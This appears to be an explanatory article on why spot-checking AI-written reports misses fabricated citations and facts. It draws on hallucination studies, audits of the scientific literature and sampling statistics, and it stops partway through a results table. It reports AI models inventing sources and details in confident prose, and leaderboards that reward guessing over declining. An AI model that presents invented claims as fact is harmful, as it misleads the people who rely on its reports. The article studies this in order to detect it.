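# Why spot-checking fails when AI outputs mix true and fabricated claims

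## What is a mixed output, and how common is it?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write from very large amounts of text. People use them to draft reports, summarise research, prepare court filings and answer medical questions. Most of what current models write in such work is correct, but they occasionally make up a figure or cite an article that doesn't exist, in the same tone as the text around it. Researchers usually call these errors hallucinations.

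A reader who knows about the problem but is short of time tends to check a few statements, find them correct, and trust the rest. This often works tolerably well with a human author, since a writer who is careless in one place is usually careless in others. It often fails with AI text, partly because of simple arithmetic and partly because of how people form beliefs.

A *claim* is a statement in an output that someone can check as true or false on its own, such as "The trial enrolled 212 patients" but not "the findings are exciting". A *fabrication* is an invented claim, source or detail presented as fact, whether or not there was any intent to deceive. A *mixed output* is a text that contains both fabrications and accurate claims. *Spot-checking* means verifying some of the claims in an output and judging the whole by the result. Its success depends on which claims the checker picks and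 on the *catch rate*, which is the chance that a checker who examines a false claim recognises it as false. A checker may never look up the one bad reference, or may look it up, see a plausible title next to a real researcher's name, and accept it.

Suppose a reader asks an AI agent for a deep research report, a long, sourced synthesis that the agent writes after searching the web. The report makes 40 claims, two of them fabricated, and the reader has time to check five. If the reader picks the five at random, they will find no fabrications about three times in four, even if they recognize every fabrication they check. They will then conclude that the report is mostly accurate, which is correct, because 95% of its claims are accurate. But it would be a mistake to rely on any particular claim among the 35 they didn't check.

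### Four kinds of error

Suppose that a real trial gave a blood-pressure drug to 212 patients over 65 and measured an average fall of 8 points. An AI-written report on the drug could go wrong in at least four ways:

- It could invent a source, such as a follow-up study by "Harmon and Lee" that confirms the result and does not exist.
- It could cite a real source for something the source does not contain, such as the trial as evidence that the drug prevents strokes, which the trial never measured.
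- It could alter a detail, so that the fall becomes 18 points.
- It could drop a qualifier: "the drug lowers blood pressure in adults", with the age limit gone.

These errors take very different amounts of work to find. A title search exposes Harmon and Lee in about a minute. A checker has to open the trial and compare it with the report's sentence to notice the stroke claim or the missing age limit. The missing age limit is a borderline fabrication, since nothing in the sentence is made up, but it would mislead a doctor with a 40-year-old patient as much as the other errors would.

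Published cases tend to combine several of them. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes an editorial co-written by the editors of a higher education journal. At least nine of its 31 references do not exist or list the wrong journal or authors. Some credit real scholars with articles they did not write.

### Why language models produce mixtures

A language model writes by predicting what is likely to come next. Facts that appear thousands of times in its training text are easy to predict. The title of a minor paper from a small journal may appear only once or twice, so the model retains little of it. But citations themselves are common, so the model can always produce one with plausible authors, title and year, whether or not it has retained the real ones.

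*GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 language models and found that all of them invented citations, at rates from 14% to 95%. Famous titles came up repeatedly across runs, while less prominent works were more likely to be fabricated. A reference list from such a model is therefore almost inevitably mixed, with the well-known papers real and some of the obscure ones invented.

Testing makes the problem worse by rewarding guesses. Most leaderboards rank models by the share of questions they answer correctly, so a model that guesses when unsure can score higher than one that says "I don't know." OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's older models on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. A ranking based only on accuracy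 would put o4-mini two points ahead, even though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

Connecting a model to a search engine helps a good deal, because the model can then copy a reference instead of reconstructing one. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that retrieval reduces fabrication but does not eliminate it at scale. The same paper cites a 2023 case in which Alkaissi and McFarlane asked ChatGPT for references on a medical topic and none of the five titles it gave existed. Anyone who checked even one would have rejected the list. Better models fabricate fewer references, so a handful of checks is less likely to find a fabricated one.

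### Error rates in current models

Developers measure factual errors as the share of all claims that are wrong and as the share of responses that contain at least one error. For the GPT-5.2 system card, the safety document released with the model in December 2025, OpenAI ran prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and had another language model with web access check the answers for mistakes. According to the news site Aigazine, GPT-5.2 Thinking got 0.8% of claims wrong and made at least one major error in 5.8% of responses, compared with 1.5% and 8.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.1 Thinking.

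The error rate per response is several times higher than the rate per claim because a response contains several claims, and it rises with length. At 0.8% per claim, a 40-claim report would contain at least one error about 27% of the time if errors were independent. Errors probably cluster in hard topics, so this is only a rough estimate.

Models have improved since. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the August 2026 update of ChatGPT, reports factual error rates on three sets of prompts: fact-heavy conversations, conversations in which users had flagged an error, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.5 Instant, on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's were over 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial questions and about 30% lower on the other two sets. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra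 System Card* (2026), published in September, reports a further substantial drop relative to GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations that users had flagged for mistakes. OpenAI chose all these prompts because they are hard, and it warns that the error rates on them do not reflect ordinary use, so applying these reductions to the 0.8% would not give a reliable figure for today's models.

The 0.8% figure also warrants caution. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its chart of factuality on ChatGPT traffic showed that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong. In the comparison that Aigazine reported four months later, the rate for GPT-5 Thinking was 1.1%. This fourfold difference for what is nominally the same model presumably comes from the prompts, the grader or the definition of an error.

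The 40-claim report with two fabrications has a fabrication rate of 5%, which is worse than average on any of these figures. It represents the flawed documents that checks are meant to catch. Published work shows what such documents look like in practice more clearly than laboratory tests do.

### Two audits of the scientific literature

Fabrications are unusually easy to count in references, because a cited paper either exists or does not. Two teams published very large counts in May 2026.

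In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint servers, where researchers post work before or without peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles. The team searched for each reference's title in an index they had built from two large bibliographic databases, and found matches for 95.1% of the references. They then used a language model to remove entries that were not academic works and to repair badly extracted titles, which reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%. Finally, they looked up these remaining references in Google Scholar.

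Some references still matched nothing, but this also happened before ChatGPT because of formatting errors and gaps in the databases. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the level before language models as a baseline and counted only the excess. Their method estimates how many references are fabricated without identifying which ones.

| Collection | Fabricated share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month | Rise in share of papers with up to 10% unmatched references | Rise in share of papers with 50% or more unmatched |
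|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mathematics, physics, computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 | 3.6 points | 0.1 points |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 | 1.5 points | 0.2 points |
| SSRN (social science, law) | 1.91% | 767 | 7.4 points | 2.0 points |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 | 1.4 points | 0.02 points |

Extending the trend from August to the end of the year, they estimate 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 in these four collections alone. They consider this conservative because they ignored misspellings and formatting errors and checked only whether each title exists. The count excludes citations of real papers for things those papers do not contain, which they believe are more common than invented titles.

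The last two columns of the table matter most for spot-checking. The share of papers with half or more of their references unmatched barely changed, except on SSRN, and even there lightly affected papers increased far more. Heavily affected papers would have become much more common if a few reckless authors were pasting in whole lists of invented references. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models give authors a mixture of real and invented references and that authors adopt some of them without checking each one.

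Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, led the other audit, which appeared in *The Lancet* on May 7 as "Fabricated citations: an audit across 2·5 million biomedical papers". According to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*, the team used an automated system to scan papers added to PubMed Central's open-access collection between January 2023 and mid-February 2026. They found 4,046 fakes among the 97.1 million references checked, in 2,810 papers. The rate was about 4 fake references per 10,000 papers throughout 2023, began to rise sharply in mid-2024, and reached 56.9 by early 2026.

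These figures are fake references per 10,000 *papers*, not per 10,000 references, and an average paper in the collection had about 39 verified references. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) counts affected papers instead, and reports one paper in 2,828 for 2023, one in 458 for 2025 and one in 277 for the first seven weeks of 2026.

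The 2,810 affected papers contained 4,046 fake references, an average of 1.4 each. If their reference lists are of ordinary length, a typical affected paper has one or two fakes among about 39 references, which is close to the report with 40 claims and two fabrications.

The two audits reached very different totals. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 fabricated references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, about twice what Topaz's team identified in more than three years. Much of the gap must come from method. Topaz described his team's procedure to 林 (2026), a reporter for China's *National Business Daily*, in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* ("Is AI causing a crisis in biomedical research?"). A language model made a first pass, independent human reviewers checked its results, and the team worked hard to separate invented references from honest mistakes and shortened titles. He put the final system's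 accuracy at 91%. The papers contained over 125 million references, so more than a fifth fall outside the 97.1 million, and any fakes among them went uncounted.

Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, count every title not found in any database, less the old baseline. If authors have also begun to cite more real but obscure material since 2023, their total will include some of it, although their sensitivity tests gave similar results. The *Lancet* number is best read as close to a minimum. The larger estimate may well be closer to the truth, but it depends on the baseline not having changed.

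Neither team has proved that AI caused the rise. Topaz told 林 that the study shows there is a problem but not what caused it, and he named paper mills (businesses that sell ready-made articles) and journals' lack of effective checks as other possible causes. Zhao and colleagues found that subfields with more signs of AI-assisted writing had more fabricated references, with a correlation of 0.44. This is consistent with AI causing the rise but doesn't rule out other explanations.

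Coverage of the audit also lost a qualifier. Columbia Nursing reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, but CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* says that none of the mistakes had led to a correction or retraction. The CBS claim is almost right, and a reader who checked it casually would let it pass.

### Fabrications that got past the checkers

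Topaz began the audit after missing a fabricated reference in his own work. He told 林 that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal. Since he studies AI and knew about hallucinations, he made a point of checking all the references. After several rounds of revision and checking, an editor queried one that the chatbot had added, which cited an article that did not exist. Topaz told CBS News that the reference had also got through several layers of peer review, and that he was "mortified".

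It is unclear from his account how he missed it. The chatbot may have added the reference in a late round of polishing, after he had checked the list, so that he never examined it. Or he may have examined it and found nothing wrong, which would count against the catch rate. The second possibility is plausible, because the invented references his team later collected follow the correct format, name real and well-known researchers, suit the topic of the paper and have sensible dates.

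In the worst paper in the *Lancet* audit, by contrast, 18 of the 30 verified references were fake. It appeared in 2025 in an open-access cancer journal, on a narrow surgical topic. A reviewer who looked up five of the 30 at random would have had a more than 99% chance of picking at least one fake. The paper's publication is therefore not evidence against spot-checking, because either nobody made that check or somebody did and failed to recognise the fakes.

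Zhao and colleagues measured how many fabricated references get past the ordinary safeguards. Moderators at arXiv, helped by automated screening, reject manuscripts with fabricated references at a higher rate than others, although auditing references is not their job. An estimated 78.8% of the non-existent citations still get through. The team also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into their published versions, and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained after editorial and peer review.

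In a second interview, with 林 (2026) in *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编* ("On 'ghost references': a conversation with the Lancet's deputy editor"), Sabine Kleinert, a deputy editor of *The Lancet* responsible for research integrity across its journals, described how they check references. Automated screening flags references that databases cannot confirm, and editors investigate anything suspicious. She added that tools cannot yet reliably identify the most realistic AI-generated citations.

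Safeguards are usually weaker outside science. Zhao and colleagues' examples include the US government's 2025 report on children's health, which contained fake citations that officials later played down, and a court filing in which a leading law firm admitted in April 2026 to errors from AI hallucinations. These errors came to light because sceptical readers can look up citations. Ordinary factual claims in policy memos or clinical notes have no comparable index, and Zhao and colleagues expect errors there to be more common and harder to detect.

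## How much can a sample of claims reveal?

Statisticians long ago developed formulas for how much a few checks can reveal about a crate of bolts or a ledger, and these formulas apply to AI text with little change.

### Error rates per claim and per output

Suppose that each claim in an output is wrong with probability p, and that errors are independent, so that one wrong claim makes the next no likelier to be wrong. A single claim is then right with probability 1 − p, and all N claims are right with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that the output contains at least one error is

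1 − (1 − p)^N

If 2% of claims are wrong, a 40-claim report has a 0.98^40, or about 45%, chance of containing no errors, so 55% of such reports contain at least one. For 80-claim reports, the share is 80%. Halving the error rate to 1% lowers the share for 40-claim reports only to 33%. It would fall to 5% or less only if the model got no more than about one claim in 780 wrong.

### How often random checks miss

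The *miss probability* is the chance that a check of an output finds none of its fabrications. Suppose two of the 40 claims in the report are fabricated, and a reader checks five claims at random and recognises any fabrication among them. The reader leaves 35 claims unchecked, so the probability that the first fabrication is unchecked is 35/40. If it is, 34 of the other 39 claims are also unchecked, so the probability that the second is unchecked too is 34/39. The product is 0.763, so the reader misses both fabrications 76% of the time.

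The general formula comes from counting samples. A reader can choose n claims out of N in C(N, n) ways, where C(N, n) is the number of different sets of n items that N items contain. If k claims are fabricated, C(N − k, n) of those sets avoid every fabrication, so

miss probability = C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

Statisticians call this the hypergeometric model. The table applies it to a 40-claim report. The last column assumes a catch rate of 0.6, chosen for illustration.

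| Claims checked | Miss probability, one fabrication | Miss probability, two fabrications | Two fabrications, catch rate 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 76.3% | 85.5% |
| 10 | 75.0% | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| 20 | 50.0% | 24.4% | 48.8% |
| 31 | 22.5% | 4.6% | 28.5% |
| 38 | 5.0% | 0.1% | 18.4% |
| 40 | 0% | 0% | 16.0% |

A reader who wants a 95% chance of finding at least one of two fabrications has to check 31 of the 40 claims. If there is only one fabrication, the reader has to check 38, because the chance of finding it equals the fraction of claims checked. Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, give a shortcut that election officials can work out on a pocket calculator. With k fabrications among N claims, the number of checks needed for 95% confidence is (N − (k − 1)/2) × (1 − 0.05^(1/k)), rounded up. For 40 claims, this gives the same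 31 and 38 as the exact calculation.

Accurate claims make fabrications harder to find. In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) added true claims to a text while keeping the number of false claims at two and the number of checks at five. The checks missed both false claims 22% of the time when the text had 10 claims and 88% of the time when it had 80. This was a simulation on human-labelled statements that used the labels as a perfect checker, so the result confirms the algebra but isn't evidence about real readers.

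This is consistent with the pollster's rule that the size of a sample matters and the size of the population hardly does, because that rule applies when the *proportion* of the items sought is fixed. Aslam and colleagues illustrate the rule with well-mixed sand: a handful is enough to find a black grain, whether it comes from a cup or a beach. But if a beach contains exactly two black grains, a handful will almost certainly miss both. Likewise, the number of checks needed to find two fabrications in a long report grows roughly in line with the report's length.

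### Checkers who overlook what they examine

So far the reader has recognised every fabrication they looked at. With a catch rate of 0.6, they would accept four in ten of them as true. Five random checks include neither fabrication 76.3% of the time, exactly one 22.4% of the time, and both 1.3% of the time. If the checker's mistakes are independent, the miss probability is

0.763 + (0.4 × 0.224) + (0.16 × 0.013) = 0.855

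The chance of detection falls from 24% to about 15%, the same as with three perfect checks. Checking more claims can't fully make up for a low catch rate. A reader who checked all 40 claims would still miss both fabrications 16% of the time and find both only 36% of the time.

Professional inspectors allow for the chance that a checker will examine an error and miss it. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), separates *sampling risk* from *nonsampling risk*. Sampling risk is the risk that the sample differs from the whole, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Nonsampling risk includes the risk that auditors fail to recognise a misstatement in a document they examined, and it remains even if they examine every item. The statistician Ned Jones describes how plant inspectors account for "detection sensitivity" when deciding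 how much of a shipment to search for pests. Later sections cover how often people checking AI text catch errors.

### What five clean checks prove

If a reader checks five random claims and finds all five correct, the usual formula for a margin of error is no help. It relies on variation within the sample, and five correct claims show none, so it would give a margin of zero. A National Academies Press volume on statistics in auditing describes this problem for audit samples without errors.

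The exact method identifies the error rates that would make a clean result surprising. If a fraction U of claims were wrong, five random claims would all be right with probability (1 − U)^5, which equals 0.05 when U = 45%. Five clean checks therefore rule out error rates above 45% with 95% confidence, but they don't rule out lower rates. The 40-claim report is small enough to count the possible samples directly. With 17 fabrications, it would still pass five random checks slightly more than one time in 20.

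Ruling out low failure rates takes very large samples. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) finds that safety tests that try to provoke harmful outputs from a model need 299 clean trials to rule out a failure rate of 1% at the same confidence. For a rate of one in 1,000, *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a figure of about 2,995 clean checks, which is more than the number of claims in a single report.

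A reader may prefer a best guess to a worst-case upper bound. Someone who initially treats every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely should, after five clean checks, expect one in seven of the 35 unchecked claims to be wrong, or about five errors. This estimate uses Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary error and one imaginary success to the record, giving (0 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 1/7.

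An estimate of one in seven is far too pessimistic for a current model, because it starts from the assumption that a 90% error rate is as likely as a 2% one. But with a realistic starting assumption, the five checks look even less useful. If the reader already expects 2% of claims to be wrong, with about as much confidence as a record of 50 claims would justify, five clean checks lower the expected rate only to 1.8%, and the reader's estimate still comes almost entirely from the model's track record.

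Bańka and Chudziak ask a more practical question: given that a text has passed, how likely is it to be free of false claims? They call the answer the *predictive value of pass*. If a share s of texts are free of false claims, and the rest pass with miss probability q, then it equals

s / (s + (1 − s)q)

If a reader thinks the 40-claim report is equally likely to contain two fabrications or none, five clean checks raise the chance that it contains none from 50% to 57%. Reaching 80% would take 20 clean checks, and reaching 90% would take 27.

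Whether 57% is good enough depends on the stakes. Under Bańka and Chudziak's decision rule, a reader should accept the report only if the expected gain (the probability that it is sound times the gain from using a sound report) is at least as large as the expected loss (the probability that it is unsound times the loss from using an unsound one). At 57%, the reader should accept only if the loss is no more than about 1.3 times the gain. This might hold for a briefing that nobody will act on, but hardly for a medical summary or a court filing.

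Kaur measures the strength of a clean result by its *likelihood ratio*, the chance of that result if things are bad divided by its chance if things are fine. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio closer to zero is stronger reassurance. She gets 0.77 for 520 clean trials when comparing a failure rate of one in 1,000 with one in 2,000, and describes this as barely distinguishable from 1. The reader's five clean checks give a similar ratio, 0.76.

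She argues more broadly that clean results are good evidence when failures would be common. Similarly, five clean reference checks almost rule out a list as bad as the one in the worst paper in the *Lancet* audit.

### When errors cluster

The formulas above assume that the reader picks claims at random and that every fabrication matters equally. Readers rarely pick at random, as the next section shows, and an invented drug dose can do more harm than an invented page number. The formula for the share of flawed outputs also assumes that errors are independent, and whether they are matters a great deal for spot-checking.

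Two models might each get 2% of claims wrong in 40-claim reports. The first model's errors are independent, so 55% of its reports contain at least one. The second makes no errors in nine out of ten reports and eight errors in the tenth. A reader checks five random claims in a report and finds them all correct.

- With scattered errors, the chance that the report contains an error falls from 55% to 51%. The whole improvement comes from the five claims the reader has verified, and the other 35 are exactly as doubtful as before.
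- With clustered errors, the chance falls from 10% to about 3%, because five random checks would have exposed a report with eight errors 69% of the time.

A sample is informative about the unchecked claims only to the extent that errors are correlated. Spot-checking works better on human authors than on AI because human authors' errors are more correlated.

AI errors cluster to some extent. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) asked three AI tools questions about 300 documents on the legal fight over TikTok in the United States. Of the 40 responses, 12 contained hallucinations, and those responses averaged 1.5 to 4 hallucinations each, depending on the tool. Most of the hallucinations were overconfident readings of a source, such as a senator's opinion restated as fact. The study was small, covered mid-2025 tools, and had one person marking the errors.

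A much larger test suggests that errors cluster less in the best current systems. In *AgenticFinBench*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) put 230 real financial questions to 18 AI agents and had another agent audit every claim in the answers. They counted a claim as hallucinated if nothing the agent had retrieved supported it and outside evidence contradicted it. The table compares the results for four of the agents with what the formula for independent errors predicts. Codex CLI, Pi and Trae Work are programs that run a model as an agent.

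| Agent | Claims per response | Hallucinated claims | Responses affected, predicted | Responses affected, observed | Hallucinated claims per affected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol on Codex CLI | 46 | 0.09% | 4% | 3% | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 on Pi | 56 | 0.20% | 11% | 11% | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on Pi | 127 | 0.62% | 55% | 42% | 1.9 |
| Seed-2.1-pro on Trae Work | 49 | 2.13% | 65% | 47% | 2.2 |

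The formula's prediction is almost exact for Claude Opus 5.5. About 26 hallucinated claims were spread over 25 responses, and nearly every one was the only hallucination among about 50 other claims. Fewer of Seed-2.1-pro's responses were affected than the formula predicts, partly because its errors clustered more and partly because its responses differed in length. But even if a 49-claim response contained two hallucinated claims, five random checks would miss both about 80% of the time.

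The pattern changes if the count includes claims that the audit could neither confirm nor refute. Together with the hallucinated claims, these made up 2.12% of Claude Opus 5.5's claims. The formula predicts that 70% of responses would contain at least one claim of either kind, but only 40% did, and a tenth of the questions accounted for 64% of these claims. Presumably there is little public evidence on some questions. So a reader who samples an answer may well notice if it is poorly sourced throughout, but has little chance of finding a single false figure in a well-sourced one.

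The last column is approximate because the counts of hallucinated claims are small and the auditing agent agreed with expert labels on only about 92% of sampled claims. But the *Lancet* audit found a similar pattern in published papers.

Errors can also cluster within a single report, for instance in one paragraph on an obscure subject. Clustering makes no difference to a reader who picks claims at random, because every claim is equally likely to be picked, but it does matter to a reader who checks one whole paragraph. If the 40 claims fall into eight paragraphs of five, and both fabrications are in the same paragraph, checking one random paragraph misses them 88% of the time, compared with 76% for checking five claims picked at random from the whole report.

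### Estimating a rate and certifying a report

Sampling does work very well for estimating an overall error rate. Suppose a company has 1,000 AI-written reports with 40 claims each, and someone checks 400 claims drawn at random from all 40,000. If eight are wrong, the error rate is about 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 4%. Checking only 1% of the claims therefore gives an estimate precise enough to detect that a new model is much worse than the old one, or to decide whether the reports are worth buying. Clustering doesn't undermine this estimate as long as each claim is drawn separately.

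Researchers who evaluate AI often want this kind of average. For example, *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) treats the evaluation of language models as a statistical estimation problem and works out how many human ratings are needed when a model's ratings supplement them.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an expert review of 100 claims sampled from 14,274 that an automated verifier had accepted. The experts found five errors, all small departures from the guidelines, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170. After adjusting for the way the sample was drawn, the study estimates that 3.2% of the accepted claims, or about 452, are wrong, with a plausible range of 95 to 963. This estimate is useful to a hospital choosing a system, but the experts identified only five of the estimated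 452 errors, and a doctor reading one answer can't tell whether it contains any of the others.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) draws the same distinction between two kinds of mathematical guarantee. One limits the average error rate over many cases, while the other, which is much more demanding, limits the chance of accepting each individual false claim. Someone relying on a particular sentence needs the second kind.

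Factories and auditors mostly need the first. In *acceptance sampling*, an inspector tests some items from a batch and accepts or rejects the whole batch based on how many are defective. Aslam and colleagues trace the method to tables that Dodge and Romig developed in the 1930s. Even the strictest plans, which reject a batch if the inspector finds a single defect, let some defects through. That is acceptable when a buyer can replace an occasional bad bolt.

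Financial auditors likewise begin by deciding how much error they can accept. The PCAOB calls this the *tolerable rate* when auditors test whether a company follows its own controls, such as a rule that a manager must approve every payment. In its standard's example, an auditor who sets a tolerable rate of 5% and finds no deviations in a sample of 60 items may conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5% is acceptably low. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of finding no deviations in 60 items would be just under 5% (0.95^60), but even a lower rate could still mean dozens of unapproved payments.

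*Discovery sampling* sounds closer to what a reader of AI text wants, because auditors use it to look for rare problems. According to AccountingTools' *Discovery sampling definition*, it is meant for cases where errors are expected to be quite rare, and if the sample contains none, the auditor assumes the true rate is below a chosen minimum. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Presence/Absence Discovery Sampling (Discover Unacceptable Grid Cells)* applies the idea to areas divided into grid cells, using the hypergeometric model. But the auditor still has to choose how many bad items the sample should be able to detect, and the required sample size depends heavily on that choice.

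The next table shows how many clean checks are needed for 95% confidence that a collection contains fewer than a given number of bad items. The figure of 94 comes from *Planning*, a chapter of an online guide to audit sampling, and the figure of 103 comes from Aslam and colleagues. The rest follow from the same formula.

| Collection | Bad items to rule out | Clean random checks needed | Share checked |
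|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ledger items | 30 or more | 94 | 9% |
| 1,000 ledger items | 1 or more | 950 | 95% |
| 400 voting precincts | 10 or more | 103 | 26% |
| 400 voting precincts | 1 or more | 380 | 95% |
| 40 claims | 2 or more | 31 | 78% |
| 40 claims | 1 or more | 38 | 95% |

The election example shows one way to set a tolerable number. If a candidate has won by 1% of the vote, and nobody would dare to alter more than a fifth of the votes in any precinct, then a cheat would have to corrupt at least 10 of 400 precincts to change the winner. An audit can therefore miss one or two corrupted precincts and still confirm the result. Aslam and colleagues state that finding out whether *any* fraud occurred would require testing every precinct.

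A reader can sometimes set such a limit. If a report's conclusion rests on 30 independent studies, one invented study may not change it, and a sample could show that most of the 30 exist. More often a particular claim matters by itself, like the precedent a legal argument depends on or the dose in a treatment plan. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine every such item instead of sampling, because "acceptance of some sampling risk is not justified".

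## Which claims do people choose to check, and where do the fabrications lie?

Auditors often choose their samples at random, but someone reading an AI-written report is more likely to check whatever is convenient, such as a date, a famous name or a link that opens with one click. Statisticians call this a *convenience sample*. It does little harm if errors are equally common among claims that are easy and hard to check. But if errors are more common among the hard ones, a convenience sample tends to find fewer of them than a random sample of the same size.

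Suppose 20 of the 40 claims in the report are easy to check and 20 are hard, perhaps because they concern obscure studies or require reading a long paper. Both fabrications are among the hard claims. A reader who checks only easy claims will find neither fabrication, even after checking all 20. Checking 20 claims chosen at random from all 40 would find at least one fabrication 76% of the time.

A reader who treats checks of easy claims as a random sample will also be much too confident in the report. If the chance that the report contains no fabrications starts at 50%, 20 clean random checks would raise it to 80%, but 20 clean checks of easy claims would leave it at 50%, because those claims would have checked out whether or not the report contained fabrications.

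Most readers presumably check a mixture. The table assumes that the reader picks at random within each group and recognises any fabrication they check.

| Five claims checked | Chance of finding at least one fabrication |
|---|---|
| 5 easy | 0% |
| 4 easy, 1 hard | 10% |
| 3 easy, 2 hard | 19% |
| 5 at random from all 40 | 24% |
| 2 easy, 3 hard | 28% |
| 5 hard | 45% |

Choosing which claims to check can help, since a reader who goes straight to the hard ones does nearly twice as well as chance. Random checks have the advantage of a 24% success rate wherever the fabrications are. Whether a reader's own choices beat that rate depends on where models make errors and which claims draw readers' attention.

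### Obscure subjects

Research on where errors fall within a text largely began with *FActScore*, in which Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people. Annotators split each biography into single facts and checked them against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 58% of ChatGPT's facts, but the share fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Even for PerplexityAI, which combined a model with a search engine, the share fell by half from the best-known people to the most obscure.

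Newer models know far more, but they still do worse on rare facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, without web search. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original text up to that fact and had it continue. Then they asked about the fact in ordinary questions. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. When it answered without reasoning first, it could recall 84.6% of the stored popular facts but only 63.3% of the stored rare ones. Reasoning first raised these figures to about 96% and 83%.

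These results suggest that the best models have usually learned rare facts but can't always retrieve them, whereas researchers had often assumed that models never learned them. Readers see much the same errors either way. The gap is probably wider for the subjects of many research reports, because even the least-viewed fifth of these pages covers things notable enough for Wikipedia.

Models are most likely to make things up about subjects that are real but little known. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models short questions about artworks and research papers. The team had invented some of these works, while others were real but obscure, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models tended to decline questions about the invented works but guess about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that a model has just enough information about an obscure work to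 prompt a guess.

The same pattern appears in citations. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, had GPT-4o write six short literature reviews on three mental disorders. The model fabricated 6% of its citations on major depression, 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder, which has received much less research. On binge eating disorder, the rate was 17% in a general overview and 46% in a review of digital treatments. On body dysmorphic disorder, the general overview had the higher rate, though the samples were small.

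Error rates can also differ a lot between topics within a single specialty. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* covers 30 references on each of ten topics in neurocritical care. The share with errors ranged from 37% for reversing blood thinners after a brain haemorrhage to 73% for seizures that resist repeated treatment. Thirty references per topic are too few to rank the topics reliably, but a reader who checked only one topic could easily misjudge the others.

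### Later passages

Min and colleagues also found that claims near the end of a biography were less accurate than those near the beginning. They suggested that this happens because biographies open with widely published facts, such as nationality and profession, and because early errors may lead to later ones.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested these explanations on GPT-4o in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. In the biographies GPT-4o wrote, 97% of the facts in the first sentence were correct, compared with 92% in the second and about 91% in all sentences after the first. To see whether errors spread, they made the first sentence false and had the model continue. The rest of the biography was just as accurate as before. Varying the amount of text before a passage on the person's career also made almost no difference to that passage's accuracy.

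Accuracy fell when the model had to write more about a single topic. When it wrote 400 words on a person's early life and 400 on their career, 86.0% of the facts were correct. When it covered both topics in each 400-word answer, 88.3% were. The experimenters conclude that the model uses its most reliable facts first and then turns to less certain ones. A claim's position therefore partly reflects how obscure it is, and someone who checks the opening of a text is checking its most reliable part.

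Some models show a steeper decline when summarizing long documents. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) divided summaries into five equal parts and scored how well the source document supported each part. For the longest documents, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.76 in the first part and 0.61 in the last. Mistral 7B showed no consistent decline. Both models are small, and GPT-4o is now old, so the size of the effect in current systems is uncertain.

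Fan and colleagues asked newer models an opening question and two follow-ups on law, research or medicine, and hallucination rates rose with each turn. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first answer reappeared later. In coding conversations the rates fell, apparently because the follow-up questions were narrower.

### Details that take longer to check

Fan and colleagues measured both invented references, which a title search exposes, and claims the cited source does not support, which take longer to find. Their automated judge searched for each cited source and, where possible, checked the claim against the full text. The table gives the results for research questions.

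| Model | Web search | Source missing or wrong | Content not supported by the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | No | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Yes | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 7.0% | 29.5% |

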